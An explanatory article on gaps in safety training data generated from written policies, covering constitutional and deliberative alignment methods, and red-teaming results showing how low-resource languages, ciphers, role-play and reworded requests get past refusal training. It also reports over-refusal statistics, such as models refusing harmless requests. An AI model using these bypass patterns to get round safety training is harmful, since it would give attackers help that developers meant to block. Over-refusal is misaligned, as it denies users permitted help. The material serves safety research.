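# Blind spots in safety training data generated from written policies

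## How is safety training data made from a written policy?

In safety training, developers teach a large language model to refuse some requests. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and then to follow instructions, but it will often help with a forgery as readily as with a harmless task. The developer then trains it further on examples, each of which pairs a request with a good response or with a judgement about which of several responses is better. The examples are based on a policy, which is the developer's written rules on what the model may answer, what it must refuse and what it should answer only in part. Developers also call this document a specification or a constitution.

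People used to write and label most of these examples, but increasingly a language model does both, working from the text of the policy. This model is called the generator, and the requests and responses it writes are called synthetic safety data.

Safety training can fail in two ways. The trained model may answer requests the policy forbids, and a request worded or structured to make it do so is called a jailbreak. The model may also refuse requests the policy allows, which is called over-refusal. A common example is a model that will not explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) because the request contains the word "kill". Many developers add a guard classifier, a separate model that blocks harmful inputs to the main model or harmful outputs from it. They can train this classifier on data generated from the policy too, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models,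 did with its Constitutional Classifiers.

### When people wrote the data

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the older method at Anthropic. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot and make it behave badly, which produced 38,961 attacks. At each turn, the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, which scores responses for harmlessness, and used its scores as the reward when they trained the chatbot.

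This data also had blind spots. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers, who were paid by the task, reused one template over and over. The models had been trained on Python code, but the researchers found no attacks that asked for harmful code. Company staff knew of a class of role-play attacks that never appeared in the data. Agreement on what counted as a successful attack was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 means perfect agreement). The researchers also could not be sure that workers who asked about explosives or drug synthesis could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Complaints about the coverage of synthetic data should be weighed against this baseline, which was not high.

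Developers had several reasons to move away from human-collected data. Ganguli and colleagues themselves call manual attacks expensive and possibly slow at scale. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI add that when the policy changes, someone has to relabel human data or collect it again. Instructions are also not always conveyed fully to annotators. In one of the paper's experiments, some annotators preferred answers to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

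Mu and colleagues then compared a model trained on human safety labels with one trained on a reward that another language model computed from short written rules, such as whether a response contains an apology or passes judgement on the user. Human evaluators found no unsafe answers from the model trained on human labels, but it answered only 84.7% of the requests it should have answered. The rule-based model was slightly less safe, giving safe responses 97.3% of the time, but it over-refused much less, answering 97.0% of the requests it should have answered. People had to label only 518 responses for the rule-based method.

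*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason, which is that fewer people are qualified to judge models' answers as the models grow more capable. This is the problem that money is least likely to fix.

### Constitutional AI

The idea of replacing the labellers with a written document goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), also from Anthropic. The constitution was a list of 16 short principles about harm, which the researchers say they chose in a rather ad hoc way.

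The researchers began with a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It usually complied with requests designed to draw out harmful answers. They then had the same model criticise its answer using a principle picked at random from the list, and rewrite the answer to remove the fault. They did this four times per request and fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful of each pair using a random principle. Those choices were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People still labelled data for helpfulness, but not for harm.

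Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues had changed the judging instructions. They now told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless, whereas the older labels had rewarded evasion.

Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harm, and a pretrained model, shown a few examples, wrote another 140,335. The researchers generated 491,142 more for reinforcement learning, so people had written only about 6% of the total. The principles guided only the critiques, the rewriting and the choices between answers, while the model wrote its requests by imitating examples.

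### One request, followed through deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, works from a policy far longer than 16 principles. The company used it for its o-series of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. As an example, we can imagine that the training data included a user's request for help making a convincing disabled-parking placard. The request is actually a test case, for which Guan and colleagues print the finished o1 model's reply.

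The process starts with a written policy, which has a section for each category of harm, such as self-harm, extremism and illicit behaviour. Each section sets out which requests the model should answer, which it should refuse and which need a "safe completion", a careful partial answer. The section on illicit behaviour allows the model to classify, translate or summarise material about crime, and to describe crime historically. It does not allow advice that would help someone commit a violent crime or a non-violent one, such as forging a placard. Separate style guidelines describe how a refusal should read.

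The request comes next. It is taken from an existing collection and already has a category label, which in this example is illicit behaviour. It may be a single question or a conversation of several turns. The detailed rules for one category take up between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens (word fragments), and the rules for all the categories together would not fit in the model's input. The researchers therefore use the label to assemble a version of the policy with full detail on the relevant category and a summary of the rest.

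A helpful-only reasoning model receives the request and this tailored policy, with an instruction to cite the passages that apply. It writes a chain of thought and an answer. For the placard request, the model would use its chain of thought to identify the request as asking for help forging an official document, cite the rule against facilitating wrongdoing, and conclude that it should refuse. Its answer would be a refusal in one short sentence.

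A judge, another reasoning model given the same policy text, then scores the notes and the answer together several times. The researchers keep the lowest score, since any single reading may miss a fault, and discard low-scoring examples.

The researchers then delete the policy from the input, leaving the request, the notes that cite the policy, and the answer. They fine-tune the original model on these triples, along with ordinary training data for its other abilities. Since the rules no longer appear in the input, the model can reproduce the notes only if it has learned the rules.

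In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model gets safety-relevant requests without the policy and writes its own notes and answers. The judge still has the policy, and its scores for the answers serve as the reward. This time, Guan and colleagues hid the notes from the judge because rewarding good-looking reasoning might teach the model to write deceptive reasoning.

In experiments on a smaller model, the notes referred to the right category of policy for 75% of the requests that called for refusal, compared with 27% for a version without safety training. The trained model also followed the policy better than an untrained one that had only a summary of the policy in its input. Using safety data in only one of the two training stages gave intermediate results. No person wrote or labelled any of the answers, but people did supply some of the background labels given to the judge.

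### How many attempts count as one attack?

The usual measure of resistance to jailbreaks is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts can change the result greatly. Suppose that each attempt on a model has an independent 5% chance of success. The attack success rate is then 5% with one attempt per request, about 40% with ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and about 92% with fifty. But if five requests in every hundred always work and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% however many attempts the attacker makes. Real models presumably lie somewhere between these cases, so a single-attempt figure is a poor guide to how a model will hold up against a persistent attacker.

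The human review that Guan and colleagues ran shows the same effect in real data. Reviewers graded answers to 60 forbidden requests, each rewritten with 35 jailbreak techniques, on a scale from 1 (no help) to 5 (full help). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, averaged 1.34, which looks close to safe. On a score that counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each request, the same answers earned it 0.35 out of 1. The o1 model scored 0.92. (It also reasons before it answers, which GPT-4o does not, so the training data cannot take all the credit.)

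### Generating the requests as well

Deliberative alignment starts from a collection of requests, which may not exist when a policy covers a new risk. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, start from the policy alone. Their general-purpose policy is a lightly rewritten risk-management document from NIST, the US standards institute. They give it to a strong generator and ask for requests that would violate it, covering several categories of violation, levels of severity and wordings.

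The requests come out uneven, so a filter follows. For each request *x*, the model in training writes one answer without the policy, *y*_S, and a copy of it writes another with the policy in view, *y*_T. The filter computes

s(x) = ℓ(y_S | x) − ℓ(y_T | x)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the model in training assigns to an answer. A high score means that the model finds its own answer natural and the policy-guided answer unlikely, so the policy would change its behaviour a good deal. The researchers keep the top-scoring requests.

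The model in training then writes its own answer instead of imitating stored ones. At each token, the researchers compare its probabilities for the next token with those of the copy that has the policy. Training penalises the model for assigning high probability to tokens that the copy rates as unlikely.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, the attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 12.4% on WildJailbreak, a benchmark built from tactics found in real chat logs, and from 61.0% to 15.4% on Fortress, which covers national security and public safety. Compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 94.4% to 88.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers from the generator did nearly as well against the attacks (13.7% and 17.8%) but cut compliance with those harmless requests to 81.6%. The model resisted 88% of the WildJailbreak attacks when trained on filtered requests, but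 74% when trained on randomly chosen ones. Going from 500 to 1,000 examples helped more than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these tests used single-turn requests in plain text, and that the generator may have limited coverage in new or specialised fields. Their filter cannot make up for limited coverage, because it only ranks requests that the generator wrote.

Other developers now work in a similar way. *SpecAlign* (Wang, 2026) trains on synthetic data derived from a written specification. When Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it described using Claude to write conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, write responses in line with it, and rank possible responses.

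### The request side and the response side

These pipelines therefore differ in how much of the data the generator writes. In deliberative alignment, it writes the responses, and the variety of the requests depends on whoever collected them. In PolicyAlign, the generator also writes the requests, so their variety depends on what it produces when given a policy.

A safety policy sorts requests mainly by subject. Rules on illicit behaviour, for example, distinguish violent from non-violent crime, and giving advice from discussing history. Policy writers have little reason to mention that the same question could arrive in Zulu, in a cipher or in pieces over ten turns. A generator working from the policy therefore gets a thorough list of topics but hardly any guidance about form, unless the developer adds some to its instructions. This leaves gaps in the forms of the generated requests. Formulaic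 refusals arise when the responses are generated, because one generator answers thousands of different requests under the same style rules.

A judge can filter out bad responses, but it can't detect that a kind of request is missing, because it scores one example at a time. These gaps may matter less than one would expect. Guan and colleagues trained a version of o1-mini without any non-English or encoded safety data, and it resisted non-English and encoded attacks about as well as a version trained on the full dataset.

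## How does a generator's limit become a weakness in the trained model?

When a generator writes thousands of forbidden requests from a policy, some forms of request, such as a direct question in English, appear constantly, others appear occasionally, and some that people could use never appear. The training data then contains many examples of refusing the common forms and few or none of refusing the others. How the trained model responds to those other forms depends on how far refusal generalises from the common ones.

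*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of such a sample. It reports 750 responses from 15 models, each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. Of these responses, 80.5% compared time to a river and 18.4% compared it to a sculptor (one response could contain several comparisons), while 23 rarer comparisons together appeared in just 6%. Most of the 37 comparisons appeared only when a model offered several metaphors instead of one.

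Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a similar tendency when they sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They compared the answers using sentence embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so a program can score how alike they are. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this threshold is too easy to pass, because 20% to 32% of answer pairs that express different ideas also exceed it. Even so, pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often.

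They also object that the original study had no human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares human answers with those of 23 models across 13 languages. Human answers to the same prompts had an average similarity of 0.657, against 0.857 for answers from one model and 0.750 for answers from different models. Mixing several generators should therefore recover some, but not all, of the missing variety. These figures come from harmless writing tasks. The tendency probably carries over to forbidden requests, though it may be stronger or weaker there.

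A generator may omit a form because the prompt didn't ask for it or because the generator can't write it. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the variety of responses just by changing the prompt, which suggests that many omissions are of the first kind, which is easier to fix. For example, a generator that never produces a request in Zulu by default may still write one when prompted to. If its Zulu is poor, though, instructions will not help much.

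### The arithmetic of rare forms

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that some unusual form makes up 1 in 100,000 of the requests that a generator writes, and that the developer samples 200,000 requests. With *n* samples and a probability *p* for the form, the expected number of examples is *np*, and the chance of getting none at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

Here *np* is 2, so the data contains two examples on average, and with probability e⁻², about 13.5%, it contains none. Even when some examples are present, two or so among 200,000 will probably teach the model very little. If a thousand different forms are each this rare, together they make up only 1% of what the generator writes, and about 135 of them will be missing from the data.

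Sampling more requests is an inefficient remedy. To expect 1,000 examples of one such form, the developer would have to generate 100 million requests, nearly all of them in forms that the data already covers. If the generator has zero probability of producing the form, more sampling will not add any examples of it.

Augmentation, or rewriting existing examples into other languages, styles or formats, avoids this problem because the developer sets each form's share of the data directly. If the developer rewrites 5% of the 200,000 requests into the unusual form, the data contains 10,000 examples of it, even if the generator would have written it once in 100,000 requests or never. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic built training data for its guard classifiers by generating requests that spanned the policy's categories, then translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting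 them as jailbreaks to improve "diversity and coverage". But augmentation only works if someone thinks of the form and the rewriting model can produce it.

### Why can a model follow requests that it has not learned to refuse?

A missing form can do harm if refusal carries over to new forms less readily than helpfulness does. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that this is the case. They used the term mismatched generalisation for cases where safety training fails to generalise to a kind of input the model can otherwise handle.

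One explanation is that safety training uses a smaller and less varied dataset than pretraining. The pretraining text is so large and varied that the model picks up many languages, file formats and encodings, whether or not its developers intended this, and it can then follow instructions written in them. Some of these inputs are far from anything the model has learned to refuse, so it does as the instruction asks.

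The dangerous forms are therefore the ones the model reads well. If a model can't decode a cipher, a harmful request in that cipher gets a confused answer that is useless to the attacker. Wei and colleagues saw this in OpenAI's 2023 models, where GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow an encoding that GPT-4 could. A more capable model can thus have a wider gap than a weaker one with the same safety training. Attackers can also combine forms, so the number of cases to cover grows much faster than the list of forms.

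For this reason, Wei and colleagues do not expect larger models or more data alone to solve the problem. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This standard is hard to meet with synthetic data when a developer uses an older model to generate data for a newer one, because the newer model may read forms of text that the generator can't write and the judge can't grade.

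Wei and colleagues also describe a different kind of failure, competing objectives, in which the attacker words the request so that the model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to refuse. A model could fail this way even on a form of request that its safety data covers well, so not every jailbreak is evidence of a gap in the data.

The evidence for mismatched generalisation in those early models is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. They judged it likely that encoded requests were missing from the safety data, but they could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude to confirm this.

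### What an average hides

Developers often report how frequently a model fails across a whole set of test requests. Let form *i* make up a share *p*ᵢ of the test requests, and let *f*ᵢ be the model's failure rate on harmful requests in that form. Then

average failure rate = Σ pᵢ fᵢ

An attacker who knows the failure rates can ignore these proportions and always use the form with the highest failure rate, succeeding at a rate equal to the largest *f*ᵢ.

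Suppose that 98.9% of the test requests are plain questions, on which the model fails 1% of the time. Another 1% are role-play requests, on which it fails 5% of the time, and the last 0.1% are in a rare form on which it fails 80% of the time. The average failure rate is about 1.1%, but an attacker who uses the rare form succeeds 80% of the time. Even if the developer fixed the rare form completely, the average would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so someone watching only the average would hardly notice the change.

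Training reduces the average error over the training examples, so each form of request counts in proportion to how often the generator writes it. A form that the generator never writes has no weight, so nothing in the safety training directly lowers the model's failure rate on it. If the developer draws the test requests from the same generator, the test will omit that form too.

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the form of the test. It examines AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers widely use to test models. Many of the requests are nearly the same, so the 520 requests in AdvBench amount to far fewer than 520 separate tests. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench requests have a near-identical counterpart. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly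 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

The requests also contain a lot of openly alarming language, which real attackers would tend to avoid. Golchin and Wetter used a language model to remove this language while keeping the harmful intent. Across ten models, the rewording raised the average attack success rate on AdvBench from 3.86% to 87.54%. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 10.55% to 79.10%.

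These effects are large, but there are reasons for caution. Some of the rewritten requests moved the scenario into an invented setting, where an answer may be less useful to someone who wants to do harm, although the judge scored answers for practicality as well as safety. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a company that sells training data. The datasets are also tests, so we can't infer from the result what any developer trained on. Still, the result shows that failure rates can be low on average for requests in one style and very high for much the same requests in another.

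### Are generated attacks less varied than human ones?

The most direct comparison of user-written and model-generated attacks comes from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and other institutions. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for harmful requests and used GPT-4 to list the tactics in each request, such as a fictional frame or a disclaimer. The 16,854 requests from users contained an average of 6.26 tactics, compared with averages of 3.93 to 4.68 for three automated methods in which a language model rewrites a harmful request.

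The users' requests also yielded 5,688 distinct tactics, against 118 to 162 for each automated method. This second comparison is much less informative than it looks, because the researchers examined only about 400 attacks per automated method, and a larger sample would turn up more tactics. The count per request does not have this problem, but it has two others. The researchers kept only user requests that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, which selects for elaborate attacks. They also started their list of tactics with 35 found in about 200 of the users' requests, which may have made human tactics easier to recognise.

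In a further experiment, the researchers gave a language model randomly chosen tactics from the human collection and asked it to apply them to a harmful request. They compared this approach with PAIR, one of the automated methods, in attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. On the ordinary attack success rate, which counts finding at least one successful attack, the human tactics scored 93.1% and PAIR 94.3%. On a stricter measure, which averages the success rates for finding one through five distinct attacks within 30 attempts, the human tactics scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%. This suggests that the automated methods lack varied ideas, since the language model could evidently write varied attacks when given varied tactics. A developer who looked only at the ordinary success rate would have missed the difference.

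Other work also finds that a few ideas are enough to make attacks succeed but not to make them varied. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) reports that jailbreaks built from a pool of five text features already had a high success rate but were very similar, and that variety improved until the pool held about 20 features. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, concludes that most attack methods still depend on strategies supplied by people and often reuse fixed patterns. So human guidance does not guarantee variety if it is only a short list.

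However, generated data can be broad when the developer works at it. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) generated harmful scenarios by having a model write in the roles of many different invented users, or personas. The scenarios spread more widely in a sentence-embedding space than most of the eight existing benchmarks it examined. But embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so the wide spread may mean many subjects and settings without any unusual formats. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) also found that personas made generated attacks more varied, but cautioned that personas remain far from real human expertise and can be stereotyped.

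Human testers aren't a complete standard either. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that they often miss unnatural inputs that work very well, such as those that an automated search finds with access to the model's internals. Training an attacker model doesn't guarantee variety either. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers often settled on a few easy categories even when their training rewarded variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured a loss of nearly 40% of the attacker's initial variety in self-play, where attacker and defender train against each other.

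A generator with only general instructions probably produces fewer tactics than a large population of users does. The size of the difference is uncertain and depends heavily on the instructions.

### Tracing a failure to the generator

Suppose a model trained on synthetic data refuses a request in plain English but answers the same request when it is put in an unusual form, and the training data contains no examples of that form. The generator's omission didn't necessarily cause the failure. The model might have failed even with such examples, and many forms are missing from the data without causing any trouble.

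A better test is to add the missing examples and retrain the model, or to remove those examples from the training data of a model that resists the form and retrain that one. The base model, the policy and the judge have to stay the same. If the failure rate on the form changes, the gap in the data was a cause of the failure; otherwise the cause lies elsewhere.

WildTeaming reports an experiment close to this. GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests in 13 risk categories, then GPT-4 and another model rewrote them as jailbreaks, using two to seven of the human tactics in each. The researchers paired the jailbreaks with the refusals already written for the plain versions, so the two kinds of example shared subjects and answers and differed mainly in form. They also generated harmless requests in both forms to discourage over-refusal. They then fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 2 7B from 2023,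 on different parts of the data.

| Safety data used | Plain harmful requests answered | Jailbreaks answered | Harmless jailbreak-like requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, both forms | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Everything | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

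The model trained only on plain requests learned to refuse them but still answered more than half of the jailbreaks. The amount of data can't explain this, since the model trained only on jailbreak-style requests did well against jailbreaks and had its own, smaller gap on plain requests. Removing the harmless examples made the model refuse over half of the harmless requests that merely looked like jailbreaks, so the training data also needs to cover requests the model should answer.

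The test jailbreaks came from the same process as the training jailbreaks, so results on them overstate the benefit of the full dataset. On a separate collection of human-written jailbreak templates, the attack success rate was 43.7% after training on plain requests alone and 14.0% after training on the full dataset, which is a smaller but still considerable benefit.

This experiment shows that the missing form caused the failure, but the researchers had asked GPT-4 for plain requests, so the result doesn't show that a generator would have left the form out on its own. To attribute the failure to the generator, one would also have to show that it rarely or never produced the form when it worked from the policy as usual.

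The effect of a gap also varies with what the model has to learn. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. One set detected high-stakes situations, another detected replies that could harm a person, and a third detected whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Checkervarty divided the synthetic training data into kinds of conversation, removed one kind at a time, and tested the probe on the missing kind.

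The remaining kinds still gave 95% of the full dataset's improvement for high-stakes situations and 90% for harmful replies, but only about two thirds for instruction-following. With real conversations instead of generated ones, the figures were 95%, 76% and 51%, so the generator did not cause the pattern. For the typical kind, a probe trained on that kind alone needed only about 7 to 11 synthetic examples to achieve half of the possible improvement.

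This is encouraging for developers who know what is missing, since a small number of examples may help a lot. But a probe has much less to learn than a full model, and the kinds in this study were types of situation and included no ciphers or low-resource languages. The o1-mini experiment by Guan and colleagues is closer to the case at hand. Leaving out the non-English and encoded data made little difference there, so the omission would not pass this test as a cause of failure.

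Synthetic data did not create this problem. The best-known jailbreaks of 2023 worked on models whose safety training, according to Wei and colleagues, typically combined human preferences with some AI feedback. Public human-written data also contained few jailbreak tactics. WildTeaming found an average of only 1.77 tactics per request in a sample of 500 requests from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. A generator that imitates such data can inherit this gap, and may widen or narrow it.

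Several other causes can produce a failure that looks like a gap in coverage:

- The policy may be unclear about whether the model should answer the request, so that the training examples contradict one another.
- The judge may misread answers in an unfamiliar form and let harmful ones into the training data as good examples.
- The generator may refuse to write the harmful examples, which is why Anthropic used a helpful-only model for its classifier data and filtered out any refusals that remained.
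- The trained model may be too small to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in that form, however many examples it gets.

More examples would do little to fix a weakness caused by an unclear policy, a mistaken judge or a model that is too small. They would help whether the generator refused to write a form or never attempted it, so retraining alone cannot distinguish these two causes. To do that, the developer has to look at the generator's raw output, including the examples that the filters removed.

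## Why do requests in low-resource languages get past safety training?

A low-resource language has little text available for training models, even if many people speak it. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers, but *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes it as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that most developers use for pretraining. Developers have concentrated their safety training on English, so these languages are an obvious place to look for mismatched generalisation.

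### Where a language can drop out

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse a Zulu request for help forging a disabled-parking placard. The generator could write the request and the refusal in Zulu, or write them in English and have a translation system translate them. A judge would then check the pair, and the model would train on it. Coverage of Zulu can be lost at any of these steps.

A generator that writes Zulu poorly will produce stilted or garbled requests. A model trained on them may learn to refuse those requests but still answer a fluent speaker, whose requests look quite different.

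Machine translation means the generator doesn't have to write in Zulu, but it can change what a request means. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes a translated request about hacking in which GPT-4 interpreted the word "script" as the script of a play. The paper did not establish whether the translation or the model caused the error. In training data, a translation error of this kind would pair a refusal with a harmless question about theatre, which would teach the model to over-refuse without teaching it anything about hacking. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies, adds that standard machine translation corrupts code and formulas, and that translated datasets can lose the harmful intent of the original. It cites work on Hindi in which 40,000 translated examples,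 filtered for quality, did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

The judge can also make mistakes in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues translated models' answers into English and had GPT-4 grade them. Its grades agreed closely with those of human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.86), but the humans read the same translations, so the comparison could not reveal translation errors. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter had GPT-4o grade answers in the original language, because early trials suggested that this was more accurate. Native speakers then labelled 100 answers per language. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.86 in English but only 0.70 in Bengali, and the researchers had not yet found a speaker to check the Swahili grades. Both teams were grading tests, but a developer who filters training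 data with such a judge will probably keep more bad examples in the languages it grades less accurately.

Even when the data is sound, the trained model may understand a harmful request in Zulu but fail to refuse it. The same can happen when the data contains no Zulu, since the model then has to generalize refusal from other languages. A test for this failure has to distinguish useful answers from nonsense, because a model that cannot read Zulu will also fail to refuse reliably.

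### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the answers back into English. People labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. GPT-4 engaged with under 1% of the requests when they were in English.

Requests in low-resource languages succeeded 79% of the time, but this counts a request as a success if it worked in any of four languages. The rates for individual languages were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. Lemofouet and colleagues compare the 79% with a rate below 15% for high-resource languages, but that rate is for individual languages. When Yong and colleagues combined languages in the same way, the rate was 11% for high-resource languages and 22% for mid-resource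 languages, both still far below 79%.

The combined success rate is also a clue to the cause. It would have been about 84% if success in each of the four languages had been independent of success in the others, and 53% if the other three had worked only on requests that also worked in Zulu. The actual rate is much closer to 84%, so a request that failed in Zulu still had a fair chance of succeeding in Scots Gaelic. Weakness on a fixed set of topics would not produce this pattern, but uneven translation and comprehension might.

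GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its answers were unclear, often because it identified the language or translated the text instead of responding. In Hmong, therefore, the model mostly failed to follow the requests. Zulu fits mismatched generalisation much better, since GPT-4 engaged with more than half of the requests and refused 17%. Even so, the harmful answers tended to be less detailed than those obtained with an English jailbreak.

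For their main test, Deng and colleagues had native speakers, rather than machine translation, translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. Of the 315, 300 came from crowdworker attacks that Anthropic had collected. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, contains 3,150 requests in ten languages, including English. On the English requests, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model of the time) and GPT-4 both gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. On the low-resource languages, the average rates were 14.9% for ChatGPT and 10.2% for GPT-4.

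These rates are much lower than those of Yong and colleagues, who tested different requests and mostly rarer languages. The two teams also disagree on which languages are low-resource, since Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the middle group. Resource level is only a rough guide to risk. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the requests in Bengali but 7.9% in Swahili, the same rate as in Vietnamese, which Deng and colleagues class as high-resource.

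Replacing the human translations with machine translations raised ChatGPT's average unsafe rate across the nine languages only from 10.2% to 11.2%. Bad translation therefore does not explain most of these failures, and an attacker does not need to speak the language.

Adding a well-known English jailbreak instruction had a far greater effect, raising ChatGPT's unsafe rate to 72.1% on English requests and 80.9% on requests in other languages. Translating the instruction as well lowered the rate for other languages to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model no longer fully understood the instruction. Poor comprehension of a language can therefore protect a model from an elaborate attack, even if the model fails on plain requests in that language.

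### A repair with generated data

Deng and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a method called Self-Defence. ChatGPT first expanded a few seed examples into 50 English pairs of requests and responses. About 30% of the pairs matched an unsafe request with an explanation of why it was inappropriate, and the rest were ordinary tasks. ChatGPT then translated the pairs into nine languages, and the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on all 500 pairs, only about 150 of which concerned safety.

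Unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 4.0% for plain requests and from 80.9% to 60.0% for requests with the jailbreak instruction. ChatGPT had written this data itself, including the Bengali, so inability to write the languages was not the obstacle here.

The researchers then varied the share of safety examples and tested the results on a smaller sample. They measured usefulness as average accuracy on two multilingual tests, one on common-sense questions and the other on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

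| Share of safety examples | Safe answers to plain requests | Safe answers with the jailbreak instruction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| 30% | 93.0% | 34.0% | 41.4% |
| 70% | 95.3% | 69.0% | 40.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 83.7% | 35.3% |

Raising the share of safety examples from zero to 30% made the model noticeably safer on plain requests but about five points less useful. It did not help against the jailbreak instruction. Before any fine-tuning, ChatGPT gave safe answers to 17.6% of requests with that instruction, and fine-tuning on ordinary tasks alone seems to account for the later improvement. The fall in unsafe answers from 80.9% to 60.0% is therefore weak evidence that the safety data in particular helped, and the sample was small.

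A larger share of safety examples did help against the jailbreak, but it also lowered general performance more. With only safety examples, accuracy on the sentence test fell from 40.0% to 23.3%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among its three possible answers. The model may have stopped answering in the expected form, as well as becoming less capable. Deng and colleagues think the generated responses were partly responsible, because most were simple refusals with a brief explanation.

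New training data can also make a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on unfiltered refusals raised the jailbreak success rate by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Lemofouet and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on a new language weakened safety even though all the examples were harmless. Adding a language to a model may therefore create a new safety gap.

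### What changed by 2025 and 2026

In a November 2025 study, Atil and colleagues tested six models in ten languages. On plain requests, the two closed models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, were nearly as safe in the low-resource languages as in English, but the open models were not. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to 200 plain requests from HarmBench.

| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
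|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |

On AdvBench, Yong and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 13.3% in Bengali on GPT-4 in 2023, and Atil and colleagues later measured 0.8% on GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the two teams graded answers differently. The later study also did not include Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani, so its results don't show whether the worst cases of 2023 improved as much.

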